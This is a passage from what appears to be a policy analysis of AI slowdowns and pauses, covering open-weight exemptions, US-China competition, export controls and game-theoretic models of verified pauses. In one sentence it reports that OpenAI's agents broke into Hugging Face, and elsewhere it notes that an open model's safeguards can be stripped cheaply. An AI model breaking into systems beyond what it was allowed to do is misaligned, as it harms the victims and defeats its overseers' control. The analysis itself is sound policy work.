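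However, the exemption can discourage a small firm from growing. In the compliance example, the firm pays nothing below the threshold and $17 million once it crosses. Unless its better model earns at least that much extra, the firm does better by staying below. Regulators could phase in the charges or pay for a firm's first tests.

Exempt start-ups would still depend on developers that are not exempt. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A rule that stopped the next Kimi would leave both companies free to work but remove a model they could have built on. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* similarly argues that the burden of restrictions in general would fall mostly on start-ups and other businesses.

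### The safety case for including open models

If a pause exempted open-weight models near the frontier, those models would soon have the capabilities that leading developers had paused to avoid, and nobody could withdraw the models after their release.

The best evidence for this concern comes from cybersecurity. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. According to the report, an American lab found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also cited attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks,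 in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Defenders use open models as well. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their restrictions on cybersecurity hindered the work. It used a Chinese open model instead. The developer who writes as antirez argues that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model. The break-in fits this prediction fairly well.

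These are good reasons to keep existing open models available and to cover closed labs in any pause, but weaker reasons to exempt the next, more capable open model. Defenders sometimes need years to respond. Amodei's example is a pandemic virus, which an attacker might create with widely available materials. The signatories of the July letter wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but a regulator who waits for demonstrated harm cannot remove the model that caused it once its weights are public.

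### Middle courses

Amodei answers by proposing to give open and closed models the same tests and judge both by the results. Open models would still fail at lower levels of capability. Evaluators would have to test them without their safeguards, since any user can remove them, while a closed model could pass partly because its developer monitors how people use it. This would put open-weight developers at a disadvantage, but it would reflect a difference in risk. Better methods might reduce the disadvantage, and Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules.

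A regulator could also delay open releases instead of forbidding them. Defenders would first get several months to find and repair weaknesses using a closed model of similar ability, and the open developer could publish once those repairs were done. This would delay the open developer without permanently keeping its models less capable than those of the closed labs. It would work for software flaws, which companies can often repair in months, but not for dangers that take years to guard against.

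The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading labs the antitrust protection they have asked for if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The protection would take the form of a safe harbour (protection from liability on set conditions), and each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. American labs now release open models irregularly, and developers who cannot plan around them often choose Chinese ones.

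The institute's safe harbour covers cooperation on safety and against theft and distillation, not a pause, but the same terms could go into an agreement to slow down. If the leaders stopped at 100 and then published models at 94, 97 and finally 100, followers would catch up without extracting anything from the leaders' models. The leaders would give up part of their advantage in return for legal protection, much as AT&T had to license its patents in 1956.

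Much would depend on how "capable" is defined, because a lab could satisfy a loose definition by releasing an obsolete model. The releases could also harm independent open developers. Reflection AI, an American start-up, published its first open model, Beam, in October, and would find it hard to compete with free models from OpenAI or Google. The safe harbour would therefore more reliably help companies that use open models than companies that build them.

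### The warning about dependence on Chinese models

The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, worried mainly about dependence. They compared Chinese models with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

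Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that it would need six months to replace one embedded in a larger system. Both companies run the models themselves, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they use them.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer disappears or Beijing cuts off exports. The company depends on China mainly for the next version. A worldwide halt would reduce this dependence while it lasted, because there would be no better version to miss out on, but security flaws in the existing models would remain.

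Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen's proposals include a national effort to build American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and in sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In July, Senator Tom Cotton had proposed banning contractors from using Chinese models. A Senate defence bill would go further by barring the Department of Defense from using models substantially derived from Chinese ones, which could exclude American companies that had built on them. None of these measures is a pause, and none would stop a Chinese developer from improving its models.

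The chairmen's main remedy is for American companies to publish models good enough to replace the Chinese ones, which means working close to the frontier. That would be hard to combine with a pause that applied only to American open developers. Amazon's Ergo, released at the start of December, trailed the best closed models by almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If a pause held American open models at that level while Moonshot continued, companies such as Airbnb would have even more reason to choose the Chinese ones.

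## A slower pace in the United States alone, and measures to hold China back

The concern that American customers might turn to Chinese open models is part of a wider objection to slowing down, which is that Chinese labs may overtake American labs if only the American labs slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios reports that he thought "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead.

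Bessent had made the same argument in June at the Economic Club of New York, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). The Chinese news site Guancha reports in *美财长大放厥词* (观察者网, 2026) that he ranked a Chinese lead above safety and lost jobs as a concern. He also claimed that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead.

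The two governments have since agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents and to compare ways of testing new models. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

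*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) describes two ways to win the AI race: reach superintelligence first, or publish the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks Amodei's September plan threatens America's chances of doing either, and he points out that users downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen model three billion times in six months. However, slowing frontier development would not stop American companies from publishing less capable open models.

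A slowdown by a single company sets the country back very little while other American labs are close behind. If Anthropic delayed its next model, for example, OpenAI and Google could continue developing theirs. The objection applies when all the leading American labs slow down together.

It also assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their speed if American ones slowed. According to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026), Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil American closed models. If they do, a slower American frontier would give those firms less to copy, and they might slow down too.

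### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan models this effect. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower slightly below. The follower's progress each month is the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = a × e^(γt) × 10^(F_B) + δ × (F − F_B)

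| Term | Meaning | Starting value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Leader's capability | 0 | Definition |
| F_B | Follower's capability | −0.05849 | Implied by a six-month lag |
| a | Speed of the follower's own research at capability 0 | 0.001616 a month | Fitted |
| e^(γt) | Growth of the follower's research capacity after t months | 1, doubling every 12 months | Assumed |
| 10^(F_B) | Effect of the follower's own AI models on its research | 0.874 | Assumed |
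| δ | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | 0.106318 | Fitted |

The diffusion term falls to zero if the follower overtakes. At the start, the two parts are:

own research = 0.001616 × 10^(−0.05849) = 0.00141 a month

diffusion = 0.106318 × 0.05849 = 0.00622 a month

Together they come to 0.00763, of which diffusion supplies 0.00622, or about 81%.

Now suppose the leader halts. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it shrinks as the follower gets closer. The follower's own research speeds up because it has more chips and better models, but not by enough to make up the difference. Solving the equation month by month gives the following path, in thousandths of the capability index:

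| Months after the halt | Gap left | Own research per month | Diffusion per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 38.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 22.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

The leader covered the same distance in six months because it sped up from 7.6 to 12.3 thousandths a month. The follower also starts at 7.6 but slows to 3.2 by the time it catches up, so it needs 12 months. It would need almost 16 if its own research stayed at the initial speed.

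The 12 months the follower needs to catch up during a one-sided pause already include the growth of its compute. That growth shortens the catch-up time if both countries stop and the follower later restarts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 24-month pause, the follower has 16 times as much compute, and its own research restarts four times as fast, at 5.6 thousandths a month. Diffusion still starts at 6.2 thousandths a month because the gap has not changed. The follower would then catch up in 5.74 months, compared with 8.61 months if it had restarted after a 12-month pause. The leader's advantage is the same size, but the leader has less than half of the original 12 months to react, which matters for the agreements between rivals that Gan later studies.

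### What the model assumes

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model, along with the six-month lag and the 18 months the leader takes to go from 0 to 1. Gan took all three from the AI Futures Project and chose a and δ to reproduce the catch-up time and the lag. Gan assumed other inputs, such as the growth of compute and a tenfold rise in research productivity between 0 and 1.

A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, shows how much depends on diffusion. If diffusion supplies a share d of the follower's initial progress, then:

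catch-up time = lead × −ln(1 − d) / d

The table applies this formula to leads of three and seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro lags by roughly three months on Raschka's measure, and Chinese models lag by an average of seven months according to Epoch AI.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time with a three-month lead | Catch-up time with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 7 months |
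| 50% | 4.2 months | 9.7 months |
| 80% | 6.0 months | 14.1 months |
| 94% | 9.0 months | 21.0 months |

American labs could therefore halt for three to 21 months before a Chinese lab caught up. The higher figures are probably too high, because Chinese labs' research is speeding up.

Compute offers a rough check on Gan's 81%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Under Gan's assumption about compute and research speed, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would do its own research a third as fast. Gan's fitted follower does its own research at only 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. If Chinese labs use their chips about as well as American ones, Gan's model gives too much weight to diffusion. Gan's own alternative cases suggest that a follower with a ninth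 of the leader's compute, still six months behind, would catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months.

Z.ai's experience in November also suggests a moderate share, since tighter safeguards against distillation seem to have slowed the company without stopping it. An American pause would therefore probably slow Chinese labs, but less than Gan's main example suggests.

### Domestic rules that could backfire

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead for longer. In Gan's model, a leader that normally uses half its compute for capability research could cut that share to about 0.9% and never fall behind, because the follower does so little research of its own. If the leader cuts its share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

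Even if the leader keeps its lead, the world is still at risk, because the follower's models are dangerous too. Gan estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, starting from a 75% risk from the leader alone at full speed. The AI Futures Project judged that figure plausible, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. In this estimate, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability index, which the leader crosses in about three months. Gan also assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

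The leader can slow down in several ways:

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the other country's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute moved to customers | 71% | 96% |
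| Researchers may use only models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on catastrophe risk | 97% | 99% |

In the middle column, making researchers use older models and limiting monthly risk both raise global risk above the 80% of a full-speed race. If the leader were alone, they would reduce it to 68% and 65%. With a rival, they raise the risk because they slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable, so the follower draws close at a very dangerous level of capability. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 36 under the rule on older models and 47 under the risk limit. An early pause does better because the leader stops at a less dangerous level and uses the time for safety research.

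Gan's rule on older models works in a similar way to the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November. If Gan's result is right, a speed limit could be a mistake unless it came with measures to hold the follower back.

But the warning depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, the rule on older models slightly reduces global risk and the monthly limit makes no visible difference. So people who think the winner can stop everyone else have more reason to fear these two rules than people who expect both programmes to run to the end. The benefit of a one-sided pause is also uncertain, as the two columns show. With the research compute moved to safety, the pause cuts global risk by 51 points on one assumption and by five on the other.

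### Amodei's answer: slow down at home and restrict China

Amodei accepts much of Bessent's objection. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he writes that a slowdown in democracies must be "limited by the lead" their companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, they would fall behind the Chinese projects. Amodei fears the Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding. He thinks that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

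He therefore wants to make the lead bigger. The United States would refuse to sell China AI chips or the equipment to make them, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and help AI companies protect their secrets. He believes that if the government and the companies do this well, America's lead will widen significantly over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. In November he also backed three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

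Anthropic wanted restrictions on China well before it wanted to slow down. In September 2025, it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they were based. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate that December, Chhabra (2025) described advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies would hold a "commanding lead" by 2028. The paper's case for restrictions on China does not depend on a pause.

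The American government already restricts both chips and models. The chip controls are partial, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The brief export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shut out all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Because they applied even to people from allied countries, they went much further than Amodei's proposals.

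Gan's model roughly estimates how much extra time such measures might give the leader. Chip controls reduce the follower's own research, while curbs on distillation and better security reduce diffusion. The last column shows the global risk if the leader uses all the extra time for a longer pause, assuming the first to finish ends the danger.

| Measure | Follower's catch-up time | Global risk |
|---|---|---|
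| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most because the follower relies on it heavily at the start. Adding the one-quarter cut in the follower's own research would raise the catch-up time to about 17 months. That would cover the lower end of the extra year or two Amodei wants for alignment work. But 17 months is too optimistic if, as the compute figures suggest, diffusion matters less than Gan assumes.

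tilmanr and Schaeffer also give priority to distillation, because it probably contributes a lot to Chinese models and American labs can do more about it than about other leaks. Chip controls take longer to work. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity makes little difference in one year, but after four years the follower would have a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have had. A policy that lasts three to five years could therefore widen the lead much more than the table suggests.

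### Whether the compute lead makes a slowdown affordable

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its advantage in compute matters much more than its few months' lead in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

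The United States would keep its advantage even if China's models became as good as its own. With nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or the armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for putting AI to use.

Slowing down might also delay progress less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026. A steadier pace could avoid some of these delays.

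The argument depends on the compute gap lasting. Parrack writes that it could fail if China pooled its compute in one project while American labs kept theirs separate, or if export controls broke down. The Decoder reports that chip smuggling and rented computing in foreign data centres already help Chinese labs stay close to the frontier. But Anthropic cites a forecast that the total computing power of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

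Money also limits Chinese labs. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even if the United States dropped its chip controls. If so, a slowdown could succeed with weaker restrictions than Amodei wants.

Theft is a more immediate weakness, because anyone who stole an American model or its training methods could erase the research lead at once. Parrack cites the RAND Corporation's 2024 finding that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security. Better security is also the easiest part of Amodei's plan to justify, since it only stops China from taking what it has no right to.

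### Chinese responses

The Global Times, a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, attacked Amodei's essay two days after it appeared. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory". Xiang complained that Amodei admitted pacing would ultimately need China's cooperation but also wanted to restrict chips and models and widen the American lead.

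Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the paper that cheap Chinese open models threatened Anthropic's business and that Amodei wanted to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that treating AI as vital to national security raises AI companies' valuations and makes them more important to governments. He also urged people to take the long-term risks seriously.

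Xiang is right that the plan seeks both cooperation and advantage. These aims are compatible in principle, since governments can compete and still act together against a shared danger. In practice, however, China has little reason to agree to a slower pace proposed by a country that openly intends to use the time to move further ahead.

The Global Times chose which experts to quote, and none of the Chinese experts in its article supports Amodei. Other Chinese analysis is less hostile, though Chinese universities also answer to the Communist Party. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published in June, discusses Anthropic's earlier call for a verified pause by several leading labs. It reports that some analysts think a pause would raise barriers to new entrants and extend Anthropic's advantage. But it also takes the practical problems seriously,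 noting that labs can train models secretly in private data centres, that thousands of developers would remain outside any agreement, and that both the United States and China would have to take part.

An AI engineer in China had already answered an earlier essay by Amodei in favour of export controls. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer argues that controls may change the pace of competition but cannot stop AI from spreading. Gan's model partly supports this, since the follower still catches a halted leader when diffusion falls by half, but takes almost three months longer. Amodei's case requires only a delay, so the engineer's argument does not refute it.

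Official Chinese policy is more conciliatory than the Global Times. On 19 May, according to Guancha, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States should work together on the development and governance of AI. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for risk-based testing and human control of AI. It also supports an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral restrictions on the supply of technology. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

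Neither proposal would slow frontier development, so both would give China access to technology without requiring it to hold back its own labs. Amodei's plan similarly favours the United States, because it would restrict China without offering it chips. Bessent's prediction that China will not pause is consistent with Beijing's public statements, but Washington has not committed to slowing down either.

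China can impose restrictions too. On 22 June, the day before Bessent's speech in New York, it put ten American entities under export controls, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. It also barred 46 American firms from government contracts in response to the Pentagon's treatment of Chinese technology companies. These measures suggest that tighter American chip controls could hurt American industry, though they were not a response to an AI pause.

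### Entrenchment as the stated aim

A plan to widen America's lead is a plan to entrench it. But slowing down has the opposite effect, so the result depends on how strong each part is. Take again a leader at 100 and a follower at 94, each normally gaining a point a month:

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 112 | 106 | 6 |
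| Three-quarters | Full | 109 | 106 | 3 |
| Three-quarters | Three-quarters | 109 | 103 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | Half | 109 | 100 | 9 |
| Full | Half | 112 | 100 | 12 |

If the restrictions only cancel the effect of the slowdown, the gap stays at six points, although the follower reaches each level of capability later. Amodei's stated aim is a wider gap than the current one. Even so, a follower facing restrictions does better if the leader also slows down, because the gap is then nine points, compared with 12 if the leader races ahead.

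Defenders of the plan can accept that it entrenches an American lead and argue that security requires it. Their first reason is that a larger lead allows a longer pause. If slowing down is worthwhile and China has not agreed to slow down too, the United States needs a bigger lead to have time to do it.

They also distrust a close race. Anthropic's 2026 paper calls a "neck-and-neck" contest destabilising. Two countries that are almost level each have a strong reason to skip safety work, because a few weeks could decide which is ahead. Gan likewise finds that agreements are harder to sustain between near equals. Amodei's fear of Chinese military dominance is another reason to prefer that democracies lead, even for someone who does not fully trust the American government with that lead.

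Critics reply that a very large lead can also be dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing believe its chance to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He also questions how a better model would lead to military dominance, since drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as software.

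Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial concern for American labs, and that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers ignore safety. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, because Chinese models compete with its own on price. But distillation can also copy dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards, so curbing it can serve both commercial and safety purposes. Shultz's objection about evidence is stronger, because Amodei treats Chinese labs as reckless in his plan, and the danger of a Chinese lead depends partly on how those labs actually handle safety.

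At the end of 2026, American chip controls are in force, but no American law requires a lab to slow down. The slowdown consists of voluntary steps that companies have taken and can reverse. Congress could also pass the three bills that Amodei supports without limiting American labs. The result would be close to the last row of the table, where the leader continues at full speed and the gap grows most.

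Lawmakers could prevent this by tying new restrictions on China to an enforceable slowdown at home and lifting them when the slowdown ends. They could also promise to relax some controls if China accepted the same limits. In his November essay, however, Amodei still wants to seek cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Under that approach, a Chinese government that agreed to slow down would apparently still be short of chips.

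## A pause agreed between the United States and China

Amodei would ask China to slow down while American chip controls stayed in force. Plan A, the main scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would instead offer China a tie. The group calls this year-by-year scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, from 2030 to 2040.

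### How Plan A works

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months that year. From the early 2030s, companies again train better models, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. The ceiling stops rising in 2035, at about the level of top human experts, and AI systems of that level work on alignment for the next several years. Capability growth resumes in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this date is mainly a storytelling choice, and that he would give the AI systems until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe.

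In the scenario, neither government has to trust the other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and Alexander reports an estimate that they would find 98.5%. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can enter. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the monitoring systems do not yet exist, although in the scenario they work worldwide within about three years.

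If one country breaks the agreement, the other can destroy the violator's compute, but would lose its own in return. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes this threat at length and says almost nothing about how to settle ordinary disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators want it banned. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas.

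### What happens to the lead and to the firms

A rising ceiling closes a gap only if it rises more slowly than the follower can improve. In the earlier example, the leader is at 100, the follower is at 94, and each can gain a point a month. If the ceiling starts at 100 and rises by half a point a month, the two are level after a year, at 106. If it rises by a full point a month, the leader never has to slow down and the gap stays at six. The five-year pause, with the ceiling fixed at 100, would close the gap in six months. Since Epoch AI's longest estimate of China's lag was 14 months, Chinese labs would very probably reach the ceiling long before 2040.

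The plan would also speed them up by publishing nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code and experiments, almost as it happens. Model weights and some training data would stay inside the data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and experiment on the newest models with the same access as the company's own researchers. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this system, compared with 47% if only redacted reports were published and 14% if the researchers had to stay inside. A secret project could use the leaked methods too. The group accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and thinks outsiders can correct regulators only if they see the same evidence.

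Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would lose the most from this openness. They could still train and sell models, but a better training method would give them an advantage only until their competitors read about it. This is deliberate, because a lab has less reason to rush a dangerous technique that it cannot keep to itself. Chinese companies could read much of what they now learn through distillation. But the plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, so Moonshot could no longer release the weights of its best models. The author who replied to the critique thought the plan would still work without this ban.

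Two countries with equally capable AI models could still end up with economies of very different sizes. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years and could crush its rival. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This goes much further than a pause on training, and either country might find it the hardest part to accept.

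The scenario assumes that China would sign because it expects to fall further behind without a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing sees itself as falling behind. The critique puts China perhaps eight months behind in AI models, but ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The plan's author replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so American interest would grow if China caught up. That is probably true, but an agreement needs both countries to want it at the same time.

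### Gan's agreement game

Gan asks whether two rivals would keep to a joint pause voluntarily. Each government chooses between pausing and secretly continuing its research. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, because it is safer and cheaper, but each would do best by continuing while the other paused. Without inspections, both therefore race. With inspections, a country that catches the other cheating can restart its own research in time, so cheating leads only to a race, which both like less than a joint pause.

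| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The values are calculated from chosen inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

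Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive and cheap enough that the pause still beats a race. Gan measures it by the rate at which inspectors would detect a cheat, in findings per month:

least that deters = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / response window = 0.383 / response window

most that both will pay for = (2.5 − 1.0) / 27 = 0.056

The 27 is the assumed cost to each country of one unit of monitoring. The response window is the time a cheating country needs to reach the frozen frontier, minus any delay in restarting the other country's research. At the start of the pause, the window equals the 12-month catch-up time, so monitoring of 0.032 is enough. But the window shrinks as chips accumulate during the pause. The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, deterring cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating, even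 though neither has advanced.

| Terms | Shortest catch-up time that still works | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Two-month delay before the other country can restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.5 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 months | Never |

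Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer and so more valuable, which also makes cheating less tempting. Gan's pause lasts 36 months. With cheaper monitoring, a country that began cheating in month 31.8 or later would not catch up before the pause ended.

In this model, a joint pause reduces risk much more if it lasts longer than a year. A 12-month joint pause reduces the risk of a global catastrophe to 27%, close to the 29% for a one-sided pause of the same length. A joint pause can last longer, though, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

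At the end of Plan A's 60-month pause, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about one month. But Gan assumes that a cheating country secretly uses its whole research programme, whereas under Plan A it could hide only about 1.5% of its chips. Under Gan's assumption about compute and research speed, those chips would support research at 12% of the normal speed. The hidden project would need about 33 months to reach the frozen frontier, even if it learned from others as fast as before, and this time would not shrink unless it got new chips. Counting chips accurately could therefore do more for a long pause than making inspections cheaper. Accurate counting would not stop a country from expelling the inspectors and using all its chips openly, which would leave the other country about a month to respond.

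The deterrence Gan describes is also weaker than a government might expect. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating has only a 32% chance of catching it in time. Cheating wouldn't benefit a country on average, but it would still succeed about two times in three. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 to each country for a gain of 1.5.

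The dates depend heavily on the inputs. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe four times in five, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and a follower that knows this can cheat without fearing a response. The game also assumes that passing the frozen frontier is decisive in itself. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, because the leader still finishes first in the model.

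### Why closer rivals find agreement harder

The less a follower relies on copying, the less time a halted leader has to respond to it. Gan varies how similar the two countries are and keeps the other terms of the base case:

| Follower's position | Response window at the start | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
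| Six months behind, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 months | Never |
| Fully equal, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Fully equal, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never |

If the United States and China have equally advanced AI, any secret progress during a pause immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. Whether a pause is possible then depends on how large a lead would decide the contest. If a six-month lead would be enough, the agreement cannot start.

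Plan A would move the two countries towards this case. China has a reason to sign because the ceiling lets it catch up, but once it does, each country has less time to react to the other. If both countries halted instead, the United States would keep its lead and have more time, but China would gain less. Cheaper monitoring eases this trade-off. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with a follower that has equal compute and is six months behind would become possible, but not for long, because the response window would fall from 4.4 months to 2.4 within a year.

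The agreement also lasts longer when both countries expect to do equally well in a race. In the base case, each expects half the control if they race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement's last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9. Gan's agreement therefore lasts longest when the follower is well behind in technology but still expects to do about as well as the leader in a race. Few real followers are likely to be in that position.

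### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be built safely.

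The game has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once between pausing and racing. A country that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe in return for speed. One of them eventually wins either way, so a joint moratorium delays the contest without changing the frontrunner's chance of winning. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each country loses C, which can be greater than 1.

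A joint pause can hold if the laggard would not break it:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

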